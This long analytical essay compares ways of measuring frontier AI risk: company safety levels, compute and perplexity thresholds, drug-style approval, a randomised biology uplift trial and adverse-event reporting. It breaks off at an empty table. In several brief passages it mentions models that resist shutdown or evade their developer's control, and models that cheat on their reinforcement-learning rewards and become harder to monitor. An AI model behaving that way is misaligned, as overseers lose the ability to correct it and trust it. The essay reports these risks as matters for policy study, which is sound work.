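Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and modelled them loosely on biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were no more useful to an attacker than a search engine. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed a limited ability to act on its own. Anthropic planned to define ASL-4 and higher levels later.

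The resemblance to biosafety is limited because biosafety levels mainly prevent an organism from escaping by accident, while the ASL-3 safeguards are meant to stop people from stealing the model or using it to build weapons. Biology's rules on dual-use research are a closer precedent. Jackson and colleagues consider them the most technically mature attempt to set thresholds for capabilities that could enable mass harm. The rules grew out of a list of worrying kinds of experiment, such as making a vaccine ineffective.

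In the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic separated capability thresholds from the AI Safety Level (ASL) safeguards a model needs after reaching one. Biologists make a similar distinction between an organism's risk group and a laboratory's biosafety level. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold that requires them. Laboratories are similarly cautious with an unidentified sample, but they can usually identify it later.

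The third version, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps capability thresholds and relies heavily on regular risk reports. Future AGI (2026), a software vendor, calls Anthropic's policy the most prescriptive among the leading developers because it commits the company to specific security and deployment standards at each ASL. That description fits the earlier versions better than the third, which is more flexible.

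### How the companies' levels compare

Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and many have since published frameworks. METR found that these frameworks share the idea of a capability threshold, but their levels differ. According to Future AGI, OpenAI replaced an earlier four-tier scale with two tiers, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's governance framework has tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

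Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels. Future AGI lists levels for misuse, automated AI research and models that resist shutdown, and reports that Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels in 2026 to give earlier warning.

The wording of the thresholds leaves much to the company's judgment. For biological weapons, Anthropic has asked whether a model could "significantly" help people with a basic technical background, and OpenAI has asked whether it gives novices "meaningful" help. Suppose one novice in 1,000 would succeed without AI and three in 1,000 would succeed with it. One company could call this significant because the success rate has tripled, while another could disagree because 997 in 1,000 still fail. Neither could estimate the resulting harm without also knowing how many novices would try, and nobody knows that number.

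The levels can't be compared across hazards either. Grams of plutonium and grams of caesium are comparable because both convert into a radiation dose. Nobody has shown that a model at OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks would cause as much harm as one at its High level for biology, or that either level matches one of Google's. A company can also change a threshold without new evidence about harm, whereas the DOE needed new dose data to change its own.

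The levels are only ordinal, like the scores in FMEA, but they aren't arbitrary. A model that can plan a whole attack is surely more dangerous than one that can't, and a company that commits in advance to stronger safeguards has less room to improvise when a profitable model is ready.

### A common scale set by government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned US proposal from November 2026, would take these judgements away from the companies. It argues that AI has "no common measuring stick" and that, without standards, regulators cannot set requirements and examiners cannot enforce them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each, modelled on nuclear categories and biosafety levels. The levels would cover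 weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

The proposal would place federal examiners inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities. It compares these examiners to the Pentagon staff who monitor weapons contractors. Military AI would need documented risk assessments and independent tests before use. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability.

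The proposal is much clearer about who would set the levels than about how a model would be assigned to one. The DOE can weigh plutonium, but a model has no equivalent quantity to measure. A model's abilities also depend on the tools and budget it gets, as AISI's cyber tests showed, so the same model could deserve a higher level with a large budget than with a small one.

Biosafety is the more realistic pattern because experts assign biosafety levels by judgement. However, those experts had many laboratory infections to learn from. The agencies might find enough real cyberattacks to test part of their scale, but they would have almost no loss-of-control incidents. Six months would be enough to publish expert judgements, though probably not to validate them.

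Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. For hazard levels, the analogy is more useful for designing institutions than for measurement, where it is weakest. An examiner can check whether a company has installed the safeguards for level 3 without estimating how many deaths they prevent. Even a crude shared scale would let examiners hold two companies to the same rule, which they cannot do when each company defines its own levels.

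### Three tests for a yardstick

A common hazard scale should use a quantity that outsiders can measure, that developers cannot easily game, and that rises and falls with harm. Lawmakers have used training compute, deaths and dollars. OpenAI's leaders have proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

| Yardstick | Can outsiders measure it? | Can a developer game it? | Does it track harm? |
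|---|---|---|---|
| Company capability levels | Partly, with access to the model | Yes, through the choice of threshold and tests | Roughly |
| Training compute | Yes with company records, otherwise only roughly | Yes, and efficiency gains erode it anyway | Weakly |
| Deaths and dollars | Yes, but only after the event | With difficulty | Directly, for large single incidents |
| Perplexity | Not as developers now measure it | Yes | No known relation |

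### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common approximation for language models is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. The EU's threshold would therefore catch this model and California's would not.

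An auditor can check compute fairly well from records of how many chips ran, how fast and for how long, but developers keep learning to train more capable models with less of it. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so some of these models may still exceed its threshold if McCandlish's figures left those out. If his figures included them, some of the world's most capable models fall below a threshold that lawmakers set to identify such models.

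Legal compute thresholds are useful as a simple filter for deciding which developers should do further tests, but they do not measure harm. They are round numbers near or above the largest training runs of 2023, and nobody derived them from an expected number of injuries. The EU uses its threshold as a filter, so a developer can argue that a model above it does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one.

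### Deaths and dollars

California also defines the catastrophic risk it wants developers to prevent as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine *The New American*, reports that a bill proposed by Anthropic uses the same figures.

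The law's death count is the only measure here that measures harm itself. Outsiders can count deaths without the developer's help, and a developer can't easily hide 50 of them, though it can dispute whether its model "materially" contributed. But deaths can be counted only after the disaster. To classify a model before release, somebody has to predict such an incident, and the law doesn't specify how probable it must be to count as "foreseeable and material".

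California's definition, like the similar one in OpenAI's framework, excludes harm that builds up through small incidents. More than 1,200 successful attacks like those in Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario would together cost $1 billion, but none would count as a catastrophe if they hit different firms separately.

### Perplexity

Language models learn by predicting text one token at a time. Perplexity measures how well they do this on text they have not seen. If a text has N tokens, and the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

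perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the actual text. A model that gives each actual token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. So does a model that gives half the actual tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8. Lower is better, and perfect prediction gives 1. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the *loss*.

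On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published the company's own figures as a start. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) summarise them.

| Loss | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
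| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", which Pachocki expects but cannot specify |

Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman discussed common limits in an essay on 30 November. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that their essay names no outside verifier.

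The best reason to use perplexity is that dangerous-capability tests detect only the abilities their designers thought to test for. Perplexity might reveal a general jump in ability before anyone knows what the new abilities are. It is also available early, at the end of *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it a much better guide than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency.

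### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve, which includes three unreleased models from August, September and November. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises: loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, developers can shift their loss by changing their training or the test format, and a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

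Kaplan's figures support the first objection well. They set pretraining loss against AECI, Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

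Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much this matters over time. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a limit gave companies a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

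Kaplan warns that this change of effort, toward more reinforcement learning, "may be a more dangerous path". One reason to take the warning seriously is that a model can sometimes get its reward by cheating. A limit meant to allow time for monitoring could therefore produce models that are harder to monitor. Pachocki's "other measurements" might prevent this, but only if one of them measures reinforcement learning.

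### Whose text, and whose tokens?

Perplexity has a precise formula, but the result depends on the text and on how a company divides it into tokens. KIberblick explains that OpenAI measures perplexity on internal source code, which outsiders cannot see. Anthropic uses its own code too, so only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative log-probabilities that add up to 120 for each. A model that splits the passage into 120 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, while one that splits it into 160 has a loss of 0.75. This difference comes only from how the models split the text, yet it is about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the OpenAI model that began producing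 new mathematics.

Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this part of the problem. An outside body could also keep a secret text and test every developer's model on it. It would still have to watch for gaming, because a limit gives developers a reason to make their models seem worse at prediction than they are, the opposite of what they want on a benchmark. A developer might format the test awkwardly, or train the model on less text of the kind in the test.

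Even a perfect measurement of a model's loss wouldn't show how much harm the model could cause. Physicists can explain why twice as much plutonium is more dangerous, but nobody can say how many more cyberattacks will succeed when loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70. The improvement might mostly help people who defend against attacks, or people who do mathematics.

According to oaoage, Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that worry Anthropic but harder for outsiders to check. *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the research group whose public index Anthropic adapted, explains that AECI uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. A rival that doubted the 12-point gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 therefore could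 not recalculate it.

Kaplan also supports placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic has already tried something similar. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A government examiner with the same access could set a limit based on how much AI speeds up research, but rival companies would have to accept it without seeing most of the evidence.

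## Drug approval and randomised trials: licensing proposals and the biology uplift trial

A hazard scale sets out the safeguards for each level of danger. Drug regulators go further by requiring a company to show, in experiments on people, that a new medicine works and is safe enough before the company can sell it. Researchers and politicians have proposed an "FDA for AI", named after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2025, researchers used the kind of experiment used to test medicines, a randomised trial, to study whether AI models help beginners with laboratory biology.

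### How a medicine reaches the market

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the usual sequence for drug approval. A company tests a new molecule on animals and then, in phase I, on healthy volunteers to look for basic toxicity. In phases II and III, it tests safety and effectiveness on people who have the disease. It then submits all the results to the regulator, which can refuse permission to sell the drug. After approval, the regulator monitors reports of side effects and can order further trials.

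The US built its drug approval system over decades. Under a 1906 law, the government could remove bad medicines only after they went on sale. It began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and since 1962 companies have had to prove that their drugs work.

A company applies for approval of a drug for a stated medical use, such as preventing migraine in adults, and the regulator weighs the drug's risks against its benefits for that use. Side effects that would rule out a headache pill may be acceptable in a cancer drug.

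In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which patients get the drug, so any differences between the groups at the start should be due to chance, including differences nobody thought to measure. Researchers also try to keep patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug (*blinding*), because expecting a benefit can change what people report. They name the main outcome, the *primary endpoint*, in advance, because otherwise a company could measure twenty outcomes and report only the best one.

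The outcome that matters most, such as survival, may take years to appear, so regulators often accept a *surrogate endpoint*, an indicator such as tumour size that stands in for it. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some areas of medicine most or all new drugs are now approved this way. But a drug can improve the surrogate and still harm patients. Doctors once gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular beats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo in the late 1980s, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs.

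| Part of drug approval | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Successive phases | The product stays the same, and small groups reveal the worst dangers before large ones meet them |
| A stated medical use | The maker knows who will take the product, how much and why |
| Randomisation | One person's treatment does not affect another's outcome |
| A primary endpoint | People agree on which outcome matters, and it is common enough to count |
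| A surrogate endpoint | Changing the indicator also changes the outcome |
| Burden of proof on the maker | The regulator can see the tests and stop unapproved sales |

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

At a congressional hearing in 2023, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called for an FDA-like regime to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale AI deployment. Anderljung and colleagues, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency?*, suggested requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls such a scheme "approval regulation", under which a firm may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety.

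Carpenter and Ezell think the power to refuse approval and the duty to test reinforce each other. A regulator usually sets a higher standard than the company would, so the company tests more. A company with more products on the way also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust. The regulator has less leverage once a product is on sale. Five years after the FDA approved a set of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 commitments they had made to study those drugs further.

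But Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for approving AI in this way exist yet. A drug regulator examines one molecule and can combine evidence from thousands of patients because they all took the same thing. Customers can fine-tune an AI model or connect it to new tools, and nobody has settled how much change makes it a new product. A drug that fails its trials goes unused, but somebody could steal an unreleased model and use it, so a regulator might need to approve training as well as release.

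Carpenter and Ezell also compare what regulators know about the risks of drugs and AI. A medicine could in theory go wrong in endless ways, but the list is manageable in practice. Doctors know that many drugs strain the liver, and they know how to measure the damage and how often it leads to a transplant or death. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the most important obstacle. They don't think it is permanent, since drug regulation developed alongside pharmacology and statistics, but they acknowledge that learning by trial and error is a poor plan if an early error could be catastrophic.

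The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, reaches a similar position in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It draws lessons from the FDA but explicitly does not treat it as a road map. Its practical worries include how to define the AI market, whether a regulator's powers would survive in court, and whether the industry would capture the regulator. In *Lessons from the FDA Model*, the institute adds that AI policy has focused on risk and neglected whether the systems work. This omission would matter in an approval scheme, because a drug regulator that ignored benefits would have no reason to approve chemotherapy.

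### Where approval stands in late 2026

The US has moved towards government review of new models without adopting drug-style approval. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register), provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, but the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

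In practice, companies have found it hard to refuse. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, even if they lived in the US. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down, and Fable was unavailable for weeks. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, also under pressure from the administration, at first limited GPT-5.6 to government-vetted organisations.

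Cato calls this "a licensing system in disguise". The progressive Center for American Progress agrees in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which reports that the administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

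Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI too, but argues that it would at least require regulators to give technical reasons, tied to specific risks, that a company could challenge. It complains that under the current system nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. A statute could require the government to publish its reasons and hear appeals, but creating an agency would not by itself supply the missing risk threshold.

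Several proposals would put a formal power into law:

- In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Quartz (2026) reports that it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending.
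- In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft under which developers could challenge a refusal in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.
- In October, Senator Maria Cantwell released a framework with a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).
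- In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation, including a power to block risky training.

A government power to block AI models is weaker than drug approval if the government must first show that a model is dangerous, because a medicine stays off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective.

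### A trial of beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of experiment an approval regime might require. The researchers describe it as the largest and longest randomised trial of whether language models help novices with complex biology in a physical laboratory. Each participant attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

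The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates. About half studied biology-related sciences, but none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience in the main techniques. All received four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to two arms. One arm of 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence.

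Participants knew whether they had an AI model, but the researchers who judged the results did not, because two coordinators collected the samples under coded names and mixed the arms together before anyone assessed them. The team registered its main outcome before the work began. After the laboratory work, but before learning who was in which arm, it made one task's pass mark five times easier to reach, so it could not have chosen the change to favour either side.

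The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| The same, among regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for the AI group. The main result is based on nine participants who succeeded. If two more participants in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

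The cell culture result is the best evidence of a benefit in a single task. People with AI also finished this task about six days earlier. Counting only regular attenders can bias the comparison if one group loses its weaker members, but the two arms lost almost the same number of people (13 and 12). A bigger reason for caution is that the researchers tested several tasks in two sets of participants, so one p-value below 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

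Success rates were higher with AI in four of the five tasks. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. This suggests that the models helped people get started and progress further, but the steps are not independent tests, since anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones.

### How many people are enough?

The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Given the internet group's 6.6% completion rate, that interval corresponds to a rate with AI of anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. The trial is therefore compatible with AI greatly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

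Statisticians can calculate the necessary size of a trial beforehand. Call the true success rates p₁ and p₂, and the number of people in each arm n. Luck makes the measured difference vary from one trial to the next, with a variance of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n. At the usual 5% significance level, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as real. The true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still if 80% of trials are to pass that mark. This 80% is the trial's *power*, its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Solving for n gives

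n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 5% to 10%, this is

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 431

| Success rises from 5% to | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 7.5% | About 1,470 |
| 10% | About 430 |
| 15% | About 140 |
| 20% | About 70 |

A one-sided test, like the one in the biology trial, lowers the number of people needed to detect a doubling to about 340 per arm, still more than four times the size of either arm in that trial. Trials must be far larger when success is rarer. Detecting a rise in the success rate from one novice in 1,000 to three in 1,000 would take about 7,800 people per arm.

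Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. With about 75 people per arm, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. At the success rate they observed, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

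Combining all five tasks in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. This estimate is more informative than the primary endpoint alone, but they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

They could also have gained power by making an easier task the primary endpoint. About 185 people per arm would be enough to detect a rise from 55% to 69%, the difference they saw in cell culture. But growing cells is further from producing a virus than completing the whole sequence, so the more precise result would be less closely linked to harm.

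### How far the result still holds

The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Models have improved a lot since then, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate even for models of that time. A developer in late 2026 could not reasonably cite the result as evidence that a new model gives novices little help.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect for tasks done on a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

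The two studies do not contradict each other, because a ratio of correct answers is not comparable with a ratio of finished laboratory tasks. Together they suggest that good answers did not translate easily into practical work in these experiments. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

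Some of the obstacles should shrink as models improve. In one task, the models often gave participants wrong information, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. A more accurate model would help with that, but it would help less with poor manual skill unless it could watch the work and correct it. The limit of about 2.6 times therefore applies to mid-2025 models and these novices. A new trial would be needed to find out how much higher it should be now.

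### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A drug stays the same throughout its trials, but the AI models available in the biology trial changed. GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left, so participants did not all get the same treatment throughout. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the laboratory work ended. The US executive order's 30-day window for government access would cover only about half of the trial's laboratory work and leave no time for recruitment or analysis.

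Researchers could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory, a set of tasks and a pool of volunteers ready for each new model. It would still be hard to keep the comparison group free of AI's influence, because search engines and reference sites now include AI, and people who use it every day bring what they have learned from it into the laboratory. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools, and four people in the internet group reported using some anyway to help them study.

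Testing AI models takes more work because they have no single use. Ziosi and colleagues note that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models are immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A biology trial provides no evidence about cyberattacks, which would need their own volunteers and tasks. This kind of trial may not suit loss of control at all, because that danger comes from what the model does, not from how well a person performs with its help.

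Patients in a drug trial also bear most of the risk themselves, and they agree to it. The victims of a biological attack would be people who had never used the model or consented to the risk. Researchers can't measure harm to them in a trial, and the number of victims depends little on how many participants succeed. One extra success per hundred participants might hurt nobody, or it might kill thousands. The drug-trial approach fits better when the users are the people at risk, as in trials of whether chatbots make users lonelier.

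Task completion is therefore a surrogate that nobody has validated. Cardiologists could check irregular heartbeats against deaths, but no ethical study could compare laboratory scores with attacks. The surrogate might overstate the danger, because Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. It might also understate the danger, because a determined group could spend longer than eight weeks, recruit someone with experience, or practise until it used the models well. Even with a perfect measurement of uplift, a regulator would not know how many people would attempt an attack and would have no agreed risk threshold.

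### What a trial adds to a benchmark

These weaknesses are mostly worse in benchmarks. A trial with a comparison group measures uplift, whereas a benchmark score shows only what a model can answer. Both studies produced findings that testing models alone could not have. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models. In the laboratory study, participants who used the models more were not detectably more successful at cell culture.

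In a companion study to the laboratory trial, specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed them, which is very hard to reconcile with a true rate of 27%. The trial was too small to rule out that AI doubled the success rate, but it was large enough to show that the forecast for the AI group was far too high. That forecast would have misled anyone who used it to estimate uplift for a risk model.

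Trials are too slow and expensive to replace benchmarks for every release. Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% would take about 860 participants, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Developers could instead run a large trial occasionally and check whether models with higher benchmark scores also give people more help in the laboratory. If they do, benchmark scores could serve as a surrogate for laboratory uplift between trials, though the link between laboratory uplift and an attack would remain untested.

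## Chatbots and self-harm: adverse-event reporting and population estimates

Drug regulators keep monitoring a medicine after they approve it because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, by the rule of three. Chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people without having to pass a trial, so evidence about their rare harms has to come mostly from ordinary use. Self-harm is among the gravest of these harms and among the hardest to study, because many of the people affected were in distress before they opened the chatbot.

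### How drug regulators monitor side effects

Drug-safety monitoring starts with a *case definition*, a rule for what counts as the event. A definition of liver failure might require certain blood-test results, so that two hospitals count the same kind of patient. Manufacturers must report side effects to the FDA, and doctors and patients may report them too, all without having to prove that the drug was responsible.

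Analysts search the reports for *disproportionality*, which means that an event makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. Suppose a database holds 400 reports about a new painkiller, 20 of them of liver failure, and 100,000 reports about all other drugs, 1,000 of them of liver failure. The proportional reporting ratio is

(20 / 400) / (1,000 / 100,000) = 5

Under a common rule, a ratio of at least 2 is a reason to investigate if it is based on at least three reports and a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation.

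The ratio doesn't require a count of how many people took either drug, so analysts could calculate it for AI products whose makers publish no usage figures. But publicity can distort it. If a newspaper story prompts 40 more reports of liver failure, the painkiller's ratio rises to nearly 14, though the drug is no more dangerous. A comparison among chatbots would also miss any harm they had in common. If they all encouraged self-harm equally often, each would have a ratio of about 1.

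Specialists then assess causality in individual cases. On the Naranjo scale, a 1981 questionnaire, a case scores points if the event followed the drug, eased when the patient stopped taking it, returned when the patient took it again, or has no other likely cause. The criteria about stopping and restarting can't be applied after a suicide, and there are almost always other possible causes.

Most side effects are never reported to a regulator. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. At that rate, 20 reports would represent about 330 cases, but the share of cases reported varies too much between drugs for analysts to simply scale up. For vaccines, the US government also runs the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses the medical records of millions of people. Researchers there know who was vaccinated and who later fell ill, so they can calculate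 how often illness follows vaccination.

### Proposals for a similar system for AI

Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) makes the most detailed case for copying this system. It argues that the most serious risks of advanced AI often emerge only after release, and that most of the information about them stays inside companies. It cites social media as a warning. Platforms had no duty to monitor or report harm systematically, so policymakers learned of problems only once they had become crises.

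In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues drew on 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11. They recommend requiring AI developers to report a short list of severe events and letting users and other businesses report anything else voluntarily. Those who report promptly and honestly would get some legal protection. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation offers such protection, and pilots use it to report near misses they might otherwise hide. Most reports would go to existing agencies, so a report about the failure of an AI medical device would go to the FDA.

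Adverse-event reporting needs a list of events but no agreed unit of severity. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the size of a risk also requires base rates, such as how widely people use a model, and that people can only report events they recognise.

A chatbot's role in self-harm is especially hard to recognise. A doctor who treats a patient with liver failure can usually find out which drugs the patient took. A chatbot's developer can see the conversation but rarely learns what happened to the user afterwards, while the hospital or coroner sees the injury but not the conversation. A reporting system for chatbots would have to combine these records, perhaps by having coroners ask about chatbot use as they already ask about medicines.

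Public health also offers a principle for acting in the meantime. *Harm reduction* holds that a practical measure that reduces harm can be better than an ideal one that nobody can carry out. Needle exchanges, for example, prevent infections among people who continue to inject drugs. *AI Governance* (Wagner, Doerr and Schmit, 2024) applies this principle to AI regulation. Because statutes adapt slowly, it proposes starting with voluntary standards, which can change quickly, and then adding legal incentives to follow them. For example, a regulator might treat a company that followed the standard more leniently. American health regulators already rely on a private body's accreditation of hospitals in a similar way.

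This is a sensible way to act before anyone has agreed on measures of harm, but the measures are still needed. Health authorities could defend needle exchanges because they could count HIV infections. If a chatbot company adopts a voluntary standard on self-harm without anyone counting injuries, nobody will know whether the standard reduced them.

### What companies must report now

Current laws require reports of some AI incidents. The definitions matter more than the deadlines.

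| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
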